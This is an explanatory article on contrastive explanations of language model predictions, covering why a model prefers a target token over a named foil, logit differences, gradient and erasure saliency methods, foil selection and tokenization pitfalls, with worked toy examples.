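# Contrastive explanations of language model predictions: why a model prefers one token over another

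## What it means to ask why a model chose one token instead of another

A contrastive explanation shows why a language model gave one word a higher score than another word that the questioner names. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When the input is "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". A common scoring method, applied to "barking" alone, puts the most weight on "from", the word just before it. This is correct but not very helpful, because "from" rules out verbs without "-ing" and would fit "crying" and "walking" just as well. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out, since barking is what dogs typically do. When they asked why it chose "barking" instead of "walking", the word that stood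 out was "stop", which goes with things people don't want.

The word whose choice needs explaining is the target ("barking"), and the alternative is the foil ("crying" or "walking").

### How a model arrives at a token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. Successive layers then mix information between positions, and the last layer produces a list of numbers, h, at the final position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model turns h into probabilities. The model multiplies h by a matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into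 probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

Write z_t for the target's logit, z_f for the foil's, and Z for that sum. Then the target's probability p_t is e^(z_t) / Z and the foil's probability p_f is e^(z_f) / Z. Dividing one by the other cancels Z, which leaves

log(p_t / p_f) = z_t − z_f

So the logit difference is exactly the logarithm of how many times likelier the target is than the foil, and it doesn't depend on any other token's logit. A difference of 1 makes the target about 2.7 times as likely. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses logit differences to study the errors of open models and keeps only pairs with a difference greater than 1, partly so that there is a real preference to explain. Anything in the input that adds the same amount to both logits leaves the difference unchanged.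 Much of the influence of "from" in the dog sentence presumably cancels out this way, because "from" raises the logit of every verb ending in "-ing".

Researchers can connect the score to the input with gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an input number changes slightly. For each input token, the gradient is a list of sensitivities, one for every number in the token's embedding, and researchers reduce this list to a single saliency score. Some take the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly a token matters but not in which direction. Others multiply the gradient by the embedding, which gives a signed score: positive if the token raises the output, negative if it lowers it. Researchers can also blank out a token and record how the output changes, without using gradients. All of these methods can be applied to any output number, such as the target's logit or the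 difference between two logits.

Ordinary saliency, which has no foil, works poorly for language because a single next token settles many things at once. In their conference slides, Yin and Neubig list some of them for "barking": its part of speech, its ending, whether it is something dogs do, and whether it is something bad. Ordinary saliency combines the evidence for all of these in one set of scores. Naming a foil narrows the explanation to the properties on which the two words differ.

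### "Why P rather than Q?"

The idea predates language models and comes from the philosophy of explanation. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, starts *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) from the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But events have many causes, and people accept only a few of them as explanations. Lipton points out in a later paper, *Making a Difference*, that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. The same cause can also satisfy one person but not another. A peasant in India may put a famine down to drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing food. Lipton answers that they are asking different questions about the same event. Drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than last year, and the lack of stored food explains why the famine happened in India rather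 than in some other country.

Under Lipton's (1990) Difference Condition, a good explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, but only if Jones never had syphilis.

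The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser condition, that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In his example, he visited Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would explain nothing about the choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

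"From" does not explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying", just as syphilis would not explain the difference between Smith and Jones if both had caught it. But Lipton admits that the condition works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare. In his thermometer example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Next-token prediction is similar, because there is one context and one chosen token, and the foil never appears. The foil's logit, which the model computes from the same context at the same time, takes the place of the missing case. Lipton also leaves open what to say when several differences have opposing effects. Signed saliency scores give a numerical answer, though different methods give different numbers.

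### Scoring, editing and putting it into words

Researchers use "contrastive" for several procedures that are easy to confuse. The one discussed here holds the input fixed, compares two outputs, and scores each input token by how much it contributes to the model's preference for one output over the other.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would change the prediction, ideally the smallest such change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A counterfactual explanation would be that the model would have predicted low risk at 110. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) formally defines the task as finding, for a model f and a measure of distance,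 the input x′ nearest to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). In practice, a "minimal" edit to free text is one that keeps most of the original wording, because nobody can search every possible sentence for the nearest one.

Asking the model for the edit does not solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models on small tables of data, where they could compute the smallest edit that would change the prediction. On an income prediction task, an average of 97% of the models' edits changed the prediction when the request was open-ended, but the edits were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the average fell to 36%.

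Yin and Neubig also distinguish contrastive explanations, which explain a model's preference, from counterfactual ones, which change the input until the preference reverses. The distinction is not completely sharp. Blanking out a token to see how the gap between target and foil changes is a small counterfactual experiment used to compute a contrastive score, and Yin and Neubig acknowledge this about their own erasure method.

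One can also prompt a model to write out the contrast. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (Paranjape, Michael and colleagues, 2021) tested this on puzzles such as whether someone with a bag of peanuts and raisins who wants a sweeter snack eats the peanuts or the raisins. A language model filled in templates of the form "P are ... while Q are ..." to produce sentences like "Peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet". The templates came from explanations that people had written. In a pilot study, people explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76% of examples from one benchmark and 64% from another. A second model then used the generated sentence to choose an answer. Without any further training, this raised accuracy on Winogrande, a benchmark of such puzzles, from 54.8% to 60.3%.

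Paranjape and colleagues also checked whether the answering model used the sentence. When they swapped the two answers inside it, so that peanuts became sweet and raisins salty, accuracy fell by up to about 8%. They also tried hiding the names of the two options from the answering model. Accuracy on Winogrande was 63.2% when the names were hidden from both models, and 70.4% when the explaining model saw them but they were masked in the sentence it passed on. The sentence clearly carried useful information. But one model wrote it for another to read, and it need not describe how a model would have reached the answer without it, whereas saliency scores start from the prediction the model actually made.

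### From text classifiers to the next token

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied Lipton's question to text classifiers, models that sort a text into one of a few classes. Their example is a short biography, labelled "dentist", of a man whose specialties include oral and maxillofacial surgery. A mention of a medical centre helps to tell a dentist from an accountant but does little to tell a dentist from a surgeon.

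Their method uses the geometry of the classifier's last layer. The classifier turns the text into a vector h, and each class has a weight vector w; the class's logit is the dot product of w and h. Call the predicted class the fact, as they do, and let u be the fact's weight vector minus the foil's. Then the logit difference is the dot product of u and h. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no bearing on the choice between the two classes. Jacovi and colleagues discard it and keep only the projection of h onto u:

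C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

The dot product of u with C(h) equals its dot product with h, so replacing h with C(h) does not change the gap between the two classes' scores. The method then removes evidence, either by masking words or by erasing a concept such as gender from h, and compares the fact's share of the two classes' combined probability before and after.

As a check, they planted artificial tokens that gave away the class, and the method picked them out. On real data, the answer depended heavily on the foil. One task was to decide whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Classifiers are known to rely on a shortcut here, treating shared words as a sign of entailment. Removing the word overlap had an effect of 0.433, on a scale from −1 to 1, on the choice of "entailment" over "neutral", but only 0.006 on the choice of "entailment" over "contradiction".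 Another task was to predict a person's profession from a biography. Among pairs of professions, gender mattered most for "paralegal" against "attorney", with an effect of 0.804, followed by "professor" against "teacher", with 0.225. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. An ordinary explanation could have shown that the classifier uses gender, but not that it uses gender to distinguish these two jobs.

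The technique for removing a concept erases only what a linear probe can find at the last layer. If the prediction stays the same, the concept may still have influenced it at an earlier layer.

That task had 27 professions, so each prediction had 26 possible foils. A language model has tens of thousands at every step, and this difference is central to the case made by Yin and Neubig, who applied the question to next-token prediction. With more candidates, each choice involves more distinctions, so an explanation without a foil is vaguer. They also argue that editing the input becomes impractical when the text is long and there are many foils, so two of their three methods rely on gradients. The approach carries over to translation, where a foil can clarify an ambiguity. A French translation of the English "notebook" may use "carnet", a paper notebook, or "ordinateur", a computer, and asking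 why the model wrote "carnet" instead of "ordinateur" makes clear what needs explaining. By 2026 Tan and colleagues were asking the same kind of question about transcripts of AI agents at work, which averaged about 12,000 tokens.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The answer "dog" is plausible whether or not GPT-2 relied on that word, because English speakers expect "dog" to favour "barking" over "crying". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps both properties and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve their goal.

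Confusing a plausible explanation with a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds plausible but is wrong about the model. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. They describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

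Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Correct answers cannot test it either, because a model's mistakes also need explaining. One can check saliency scores by erasing the highest-scoring tokens and seeing whether the prediction changes. This test assumes that tokens contribute independently, which is doubtful for language. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness is impossible for any method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

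On that graded view, a foil should help. Jacovi and colleagues argue that it makes the explaining method's task easier, because the method can leave out everything that does not distinguish the two outputs. But these omissions also make the explanation easier to follow, and so more convincing even where it is wrong.

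## Choosing the target and the foil

Someone once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he answered "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that Sutton correctly explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the other person wanted to know why he robbed banks at all.

A poor foil can produce accurate saliency scores that don't answer the question being asked. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and we want to find out whether it keeps track of the subject. With "is" as the foil, a good method should highlight "keys", the plural subject. With "were" as the foil, the evidence for a plural verb cancels out because both verbs are plural, so the scores reflect only what favours the present tense.

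People who ask why something happened seldom say which alternative, or foil, they have in mind, so others have to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people do this, using 15 short scenes. One group of participants chose the alternative they thought a person asking "why" had in mind. Other groups chose, from matching options, what they expected to happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated best with the inferred foil (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and prior expectation (0.58). On the same task, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the most popular human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, which is chance level with three options. A tool that chooses the foil without telling the user will therefore sometimes explain the wrong contrast, so it is safer to state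 both the target and the foil.

### Where the pair comes from

The target is usually the token the model predicted, but many predictions aren't worth explaining. To test attribution methods on 300 sentences, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) keeps a sentence only if the model's top next token consists of letters and has a probability of at least 0.1. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been newlines and punctuation marks. These tokens are defaults that become more likely as context is removed, so little in the context explains them.

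Grammar is the safest source of foils. In a minimal pair, two sentences differ in one word and only one of them is grammatical, as with "is" and "are" after a singular subject. Because the researcher knows in advance which input token should determine the choice, tests of saliency methods rely on collections of such pairs, notably BLiMP. Yin and Neubig took half of the 20 word pairs in their user study from BLiMP, including "is"/"are", "cat"/"cats" and "himself"/"herself". But grammar determines only a small part of what a model writes, and the model may never have given the ungrammatical word much probability.

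Yin and Neubig found the other ten pairs by looking for words that GPT-2 itself mixes up. They ran the model over a corpus of Wikipedia text, the test portion of WikiText-103. Wherever the true next word was a, they recorded the probability that the model gave to b, then added up these probabilities and divided by N, the number of sentences in the corpus:

confusion(a → b) = (1/N) × Σ P(b | preceding text), summed over all positions where the true word is a

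The confusion score of the pair is the smaller of the two directions:

C(a, b) = min( confusion(a → b), confusion(b → a) )

An invented example shows the reason for taking the minimum. Suppose 1,000 sentences contain "lake" 100 times and "tarn" twice. Where the text has "tarn", the model gives "lake" a probability of 0.5, so the confusion from "tarn" to "lake" is 2 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.001. Where the text has "lake", the model gives "tarn" a probability of only 0.001, so the confusion from "lake" to "tarn" is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 0.0001. An average would hide the low probability of "tarn" where "lake" is correct. The minimum is high only if the model gives each word a substantial probability where the other is correct. This suited the user study, in which each word of a pair was the correct one equally often.

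"Wine" and "grape" had the highest score of the ten pairs, 0.0106, which means that even in the weaker direction, the probability placed on the wrong word adds up to 1 about every 94 sentences. "White" and "blue" scored 0.0034, and "summer" and "winter" only 0.0003. The formula divides by the number of sentences rather than by how often the words occur, so it favours common words. Two rare words would score low even if the model could not tell them apart at all. Some pairs are strange, such as "Bruce" and "Beth" (0.0021), which probably made the list because both names recur in a few articles. The score describes a whole corpus, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model gave both words a substantial probability in the sentence being explained.

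Using the model's own runner-up as the foil avoids that problem. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) switches off parts of a model and measures the damage with the margin, the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. Switching parts off can raise all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't affect the margin. The margin also reaches zero exactly when the prediction changes. It is therefore a good measure of how close a prediction is to flipping, but the foil may change along the way if another token becomes the strongest competitor.

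To study how the losing token loses, Oskin also collected a hundred pairs of positions per model that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. Each winner could then be compared with a token that won in a very similar context. In at least 95% of the pairs, the model's components on balance still raised the loser's logit. The winner got more support, by a median of three to five logits. A contrastive explanation should therefore usually be read as showing what gave the target more support, not what ruled out the foil. The logit difference alone can't distinguish the two, since it grows by the same amount whether the target's logit rises or the foil's falls.

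The foil can also be the token the model predicts when part of its input is removed. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies this to systems that look up documents and pass them to a model along with the question. For each generated token that depends on the documents, the method deletes the documents, keeps the answer written so far, and uses the model's new prediction as the foil. It then restores the documents and looks for the words in them that favour the original token over the foil. This works well for finding which passage changed the answer, and nobody has to choose a plausible alternative by hand.

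### Finding the pair behind an error

When the target is a mistake, the runner-up may be just as wrong, and explaining one mistake against another is rarely useful. Tan and colleagues wanted foils that would have been right. They collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GAIA2 for agents, MATH for mathematics and EvalPlus for code. The models always chose their top-ranked token, which made the failures reproducible. The researchers then looked for a pair in each failure as follows:

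1. Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) read the failed answer, with its tokens numbered, and each names the first wrong token. It is enough for two of them to agree.
2. People check this token and correct it where necessary. It becomes the target.
3. The researchers go down the ten tokens that the failing model ranked highest at that position. The foil is the first one that puts the answer back on course when it replaces the target.
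4. If none of the ten does, they go through the top ten of a stronger sibling, such as Qwen3-1.7B for Qwen3-0.6B. If that fails too, they pick a suitable token by hand.
5. They drop the pair if the logit difference is 1 or less. One reason is that running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5.

In one EvalPlus case, the task was to return the even digits between a and b, and one example in the prompt had a > b. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop with "range(a", which does not work when a is larger. The target was "(a" and the foil was "(min", which would have started the range from the smaller number.

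To find the first wrong token, the four judges start with the final answer and report no error if it is correct. They may count a broken formatting rule as an error in the final answer, but not in the reasoning before it. For GAIA2, the target is the first token that commits the agent to a course on which it can no longer do what the user wanted.

At least two judges named exactly the same token in 57.4% of cases on EvalPlus, 74.3% on IFEval and 56.0% on MATH, compared with 1.2% to 7.7% expected by chance. When Tan and colleagues also accepted answers up to three tokens apart, agreement rose to 86.7% to 89.2%, and people approved 86.4% to 97.3% of those cases. This is good evidence that the judges found the right part of the answer, but weaker evidence that they found the right token. A contrastive explanation needs the exact token because the context and the candidates change with every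 step. Even when two judges named the same token, people approved only 80.0% of the cases on EvalPlus and 78.6% on MATH. Tan and colleagues give no such breakdown for GAIA2, which has by far the longest transcripts.

Most failures never produce a usable pair:

| Benchmark | Usable pairs | Output never ended | No target found | No foil found | Logit difference too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
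| IFEval | 20.8% | 17.3% | 0% | 67.3% | 1.9% |
| GAIA2 | 17.0% | 12% | 5% | 68% | 0% |
| MATH | 40.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% | 13.3% |
| EvalPlus | 19.6% | 0% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 0% |

The losses don't add up exactly (on IFEval they would leave 13.5%, not 20.8%), but a missing foil is the main obstacle on every benchmark except EvalPlus, where the researchers more often could not identify the first wrong token. MATH may do better because a wrong digit has only nine alternatives, so the right one is likely to be among the top ten tokens.

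The rule that a foil must repair the answer selects only failures that one different token could have fixed. It excludes those where the model could not have finished the task whatever it wrote next. Any conclusion about why models fail therefore applies only to the fixable failures, which are a minority of the failures in this study. Tan and colleagues accept this limitation to get clean pairs, and they say that one could relax the rule to include foils from which the model does not recover.

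To test whether the choice of foil matters, they took 12 randomly chosen failures and recomputed the scores for each with three other foils. On average, 7.51 of the 10 tokens that most favoured the target were the same as with the original foil. Two random sets of ten tokens from an IFEval prompt, which has 54 tokens on average, would share only about two. So the scores are fairly stable across reasonable foils.

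The check is limited because it covers only tokens that favour the target, whereas the tokens that favour the foil are most likely to change with it. An average over 12 cases is also weak evidence of how often a new foil would change the diagnosis. Even if a new foil had changed none of the 12, the true rate could still be as high as about 22% at the 95% confidence level. If the same tokens rank highest whatever the foil, then the foil matters less than in the dog sentence, where replacing "crying" with "walking" moved the emphasis from "dog" to "stop". We can't tell from the 12 cases whether a high overlap arose because the alternative foils were similar to one another or because the evidence for the target outweighed everything else.

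The target and foil also depend on whether the model reasons step by step. Tan and colleagues turned off this reasoning on every benchmark except GAIA2. When they turned it back on for 21 IFEval cases, one answer never ended, and 4 of the other 20 had a different target and foil because the model made its mistake at a different point in its answer.

### When words and tokens don't match

So far the target and the foil have been words, but a model predicts tokens, and some words are split into several tokens. GPT-2, for example, splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", with the space as part of the first token (Oh and Schuler, 2024, *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*). The word "mat" is the single token " mat". Comparing the two words at their first token therefore means comparing " mat" with itself, so the logit difference is exactly zero, however much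 better "matron" fits the sentence.

Multiplying the token probabilities doesn't help either. The probability of "matron" is the probability of " mat" times the probability of "ron" after it, so it can never be higher than the probability of "mat". If the model were certain of both steps, both words would have a probability of 1. Oh and Schuler trace the problem to the space at the front of the token, because the model doesn't predict the end of a word until it predicts the start of the next one. They add up the probabilities of all next tokens that begin with a space and count this sum as part of the word before. By the same logic, a contrast between "matron" and "mat" should be made one token later, after " mat", with "ron" as the target and the end of the word as the foil.

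Words that are split into several tokens cause problems even when the target and foil have different first tokens. If the target is "nurse" and the foil is "matron", the foil's first token is " mat", which could also be the word "mat" or the start of another word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) isolates this problem using pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, with 37 pairs in each of its two larger models. A method that represents a concept by its first token alone always scores both members of a pair equally. Scoring all of an answer's tokens together avoids this problem but gives a more complicated quantity to explain.

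The opposite problem is that the vocabulary can contain several versions of the same word, such as "Black", "black", "BLACK" and " black". When Yin and Neubig grouped the foils of the target "black" by their explanations, the group of colours also contained "Black", "BLACK" and a second "black", presumably the one without a space. Asking why the model wrote "black" instead of "Black" is a question about capitalization. Such variants can also take up several of the ten places where Tan and colleagues look for a foil, and the runner-up may just be the target with its first letter in a different case.

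For tasks with a fixed set of answers there is a simple solution. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, had four models rate patients' risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. They put "HIGH", "High" and "high", each with and without a leading space, into one family, did the same for LOW, and added up the probabilities within each family. Together the two families had at least 99.9% of the probability on average, so hardly anything fell outside them. They then computed saliency scores for the logarithm of the ratio between the two sums. The softmax denominator cancels here as it does for two single tokens:

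S = log Σ e^(z_v) over the HIGH family − log Σ e^(z_v) over the LOW family

The gradient of S is a weighted difference of the gradients of the individual logits, where each variant's weight is its share of its family's probability. A variant with a very small share therefore has almost no influence on the explanation.

Adding up the probabilities of variants of the same answer can reverse the model's apparent preference. Suppose a model gives "HIGH" a probability of 0.40, "High" 0.15 and "LOW" 0.45. Comparing only "HIGH" with "LOW" gives a log-ratio of −0.12, so an explanation would try to show why the model prefers LOW. With the variants added up, HIGH leads by 0.55 to 0.45 and the log-ratio is +0.20. This method requires a short list of permitted answers. In free text, nobody can list the variants of every word beforehand, and the capital letter at the start of a sentence may be part of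 what needs explaining.

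## Computing contrastive scores with gradients and erasure

Yin and Neubig replaced the target's logit with the logit difference in three existing methods for scoring input tokens. They subtracted logits rather than probabilities, which also depend on every other token in the vocabulary.

### The three formulas

Let x be the whole input, xᵢ the embedding of input token i, and x₋ᵢ the input with token i blanked out. The logits of the target and the foil are z_t(x) and z_f(x). The gradient at token i is ∇ᵢ, and the L1 norm, ‖ ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

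| Method | Ordinary score of token i | Contrastive score of token i |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢ z_t‖₁ | ‖∇ᵢ (z_t − z_f)‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇ᵢ z_t · xᵢ | ∇ᵢ (z_t − z_f) · xᵢ |
| Input erasure | z_t(x) − z_t(x₋ᵢ) | [z_t(x) − z_t(x₋ᵢ)] − [z_f(x) − z_f(x₋ᵢ)] |

The contrastive erasure score can be rearranged as the gap between target and foil on the full input minus the gap when token i is erased.

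Gradient × input and erasure give signed scores. A positive contrastive score means that the token raises the target's logit relative to the foil's, and a negative score means that it lowers it. A token can therefore have a positive score even if it lowers the target's logit. For example, a token that lowers the target's logit by 1 and the foil's by 3 gets a score of +2. A score near zero can mean that the token had little effect on either logit, or that it moved both by about the same amount.

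The contrastive gradient norm has no sign, and swapping the target and the foil leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot show which of the two a token makes more likely, although Yin and Neubig describe it as measuring how far a token leads the model to raise the target's probability while lowering the foil's. They left gradient norm out of their user study partly because it has no sign.

Gradient norm also does not account for which word fills the position. Suppose the gradient of the logit difference at some token is (3, −3) and the token's embedding is (1, 1). The L1 norm is 6, but gradient × input is 3 − 3 = 0. The word in that position makes no net contribution to the logit difference, although a different word could have changed it a great deal.

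### A model small enough to work by hand

An invented additive model makes the three methods easy to compare. It reads three words from the dog sentence, "stop", "dog" and "from", and represents each by an embedding of two numbers. Each candidate for the next word has one weight vector per input word. A candidate's logit is the sum of the dot products between its weight vectors and the matching embeddings.

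| Next word | Weights for "stop" = (1, 0) | Weights for "dog" = (0, 1) | Weights for "from" = (1, 1) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| crying | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (2, 2) | 1 − 1 + 4 = 4 |
| walking | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | −1 + 2 + 4 = 5 |

In a model like this, the gradient of a logit at an input word is the weight vector for that word. The ordinary gradient × input scores for "barking" are therefore 1 for "stop", 2 for "dog" and 4 for "from". Zeroing a word's embedding lowers the logit by the same amount, so erasure gives the same scores. The gradient norms happen to be 1, 2 and 4 as well, so all three methods rank "from" first, even though it adds 4 to the logit of every verb in the table.

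With "crying" as the foil, subtracting its weights from those of "barking" leaves (0, 0) for "stop", (0, 3) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "from". With "walking" as the foil, the only nonzero difference is (2, 0) for "stop".

| Question | stop | dog | from | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why "barking"? | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Why "barking" rather than "crying"? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Why "barking" rather than "walking"? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

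The scores in each row add up to the quantity they explain. A logit difference of 3 makes "barking" about 20 times as likely as "crying", and all of that preference comes from "dog", which raises the logit of "barking" by 2 and lowers the logit of "crying" by 1. If "crying" were the target and "barking" the foil, the signed score of "dog" would be −3, but its gradient norm would still be 3.

### Subtracting one map from another

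Subtracting the ordinary scores for "crying", (1, −1, 4), from those for "barking", (1, 2, 4), also gives the "crying" row, (0, 3, 0). This subtraction works for gradient × input in any model, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. It also works for erasure, as the formula shows. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) rely on the same property when they define a token's contrastive score as its contribution to the target's logit minus its contribution to the foil's.

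So a signed contrastive map adds no information to the two ordinary maps. But it cancels the large shared scores, such as the 4 for "from", a subtraction that is hard to do by eye when comparing two coloured sentences.

Gradient norms don't subtract in this way. For "dog", the norm is 2 when the output is "barking" and 1 when it is "crying", a difference of 1. The contrastive gradient norm subtracts the gradients before taking the norm, which gives 3. The results differ because the two gradients, (0, 2) and (0, −1), point in opposite directions, and taking each norm separately discards direction.

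The error is worse with "walking" as the foil. The gradient norms for "stop" are 1 and 1, so subtracting them gives 0, although "stop" is the only word that separates "barking" from "walking". The correct contrastive norm is 2. Contrastive norms therefore can't be computed from two saved maps of gradient norms, only by going back to the model.

### What takes the place of an erased token

In the toy model, erasing a word means setting its embedding to zero. There are several ways to erase a word in a real language model. Yin and Neubig also zero the embedding, which keeps every other token in its place. But a model never receives an all-zero vector in place of a word during training, so some of the change in its output may come from the unusual input rather than the loss of the word.

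Ferrando and colleagues describe the same contrastive formula with the token removed altogether. The remaining embeddings are then all normal, but later tokens shift one position earlier and the text may become ungrammatical, as in "Can you stop the from".

A third option is to put another token in the gap. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the end-of-text token. The occlusion method in Inseq, a software toolkit for computing saliency scores, uses the unknown-word token by default, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*. The same notes describe ReAGent, which fills the gap with plausible words from a language model to avoid zero vectors.

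The size of the score depends on the replacement. In the toy model, if "baby" has the embedding (0, −1), replacing "dog" with "baby" lowers the logit of "barking" from 7 to 3 and raises that of "crying" from 4 to 6. The gap moves from 3 to −3, so "dog" gets a score of 6, twice the score from zeroing. Replacing "dog" with "puppy", at (0, 0.9), would shrink the gap only from 3 to 2.7 and give "dog" a score of 0.3. An erasure score therefore compares a word with its replacement, and a decisive word can look unimportant when a plausible substitute resembles it.

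Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call the input used for comparison the reference and suggest choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They point out that gradient × input implicitly uses an all-zero reference. It uses the slope at the actual input to estimate how much the output would change if the embedding were set to zero. It therefore approximates erasure by zeroing, and the same doubt applies about whether an all-zero embedding means anything to the model.

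### When two cues are redundant

A sentence often contains more than one clue to the same choice. Let a and b be two cues, each equal to 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the logit difference be

min(3, 3a + 3b)

Either cue alone brings the difference to its ceiling of 3. With both present, the sum inside the brackets is 6 and the difference is still 3. Erasing a leaves min(3, 3) = 3, so a scores 0, and so does b. The gradients are also zero, because a small change in either cue keeps the sum near 6, well above the ceiling, and the output stays at 3. All three methods therefore give both cues a score of zero. Yet erasing both together brings the logit difference down to 0, so the model's whole preference depends on them.

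Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind to show that both perturbing inputs and taking gradients can miss inputs that matter. Real sentences can have the same structure. In "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" call for "have" rather than "has". Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the standard sets of grammatical test sentences because so many of the sentences had this form. Under the rule for those sets, only the subject noun is the right answer, although a model could just as well use the quantifier.

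Real cues are rarely as evenly matched as a and b. If b has only half the weight of a, so that the difference is min(3, 3a + 1.5b), erasing a lowers the difference to 1.5 and erasing b leaves it at 3. The scores are then 1.5 and 0, which is still misleading because b alone could produce half the preference.

Gradients can also fail when there is only one cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then flattens out. At x = 1 the output is 0.993 but the slope is only 0.034, so gradient × input credits x with about 3% of what it contributed. Erasure sets x to zero and so measures the full 0.993, although both methods fail when two cues are redundant.

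The opposite error occurs when cues work only in combination. If the logit difference is 3ab, erasing either cue brings it to 0, so each cue gets a score of 3. Gradient × input gives the same scores. They add up to 6, although the difference is only 3. The total was always right in the additive toy model, but in a real model the scores from these three methods can add up to far more or far less than the preference they are meant to explain.

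Erasing tokens in groups would expose redundant pairs, but the number of groups grows quickly with input length. An input of 30 tokens has 435 pairs and about a billion subsets. Researchers have instead looked for ways to compare the input with a reference without trying every combination.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the actual input. In the redundant example, both cues grow together from 0 to 1 along this path. The gradient for each cue is 3 in the first half, where the output is below its ceiling, and 0 in the second half. The average is 1.5, so each cue gets 1.5 and the total is 3, which is correct. The method also gives each cue 1.5 in the 3ab example.

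DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, reaches the same answer in the redundant case without using a path. It replaces the slope at each nonlinear step with the step's change in output divided by its change in input, both measured between the reference and the actual input. The sum inside the brackets goes from 0 to 6 and the output from 0 to 3, so the ratio is ½. Each cue added 3 to the sum, so each gets a score of 1.5. Such scores add up to the change from the reference, which may not equal the whole logit difference. If the model still preferred the target by 1 with every cue blanked out, the scores would add up to 2 instead of 3.

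DeepLIFT's simplest rule also fails in some cases. When the output is the smaller of two inputs, as in min(a, b), the rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, although the output depends on both. To correct this, Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule that treats positive and negative changes separately.

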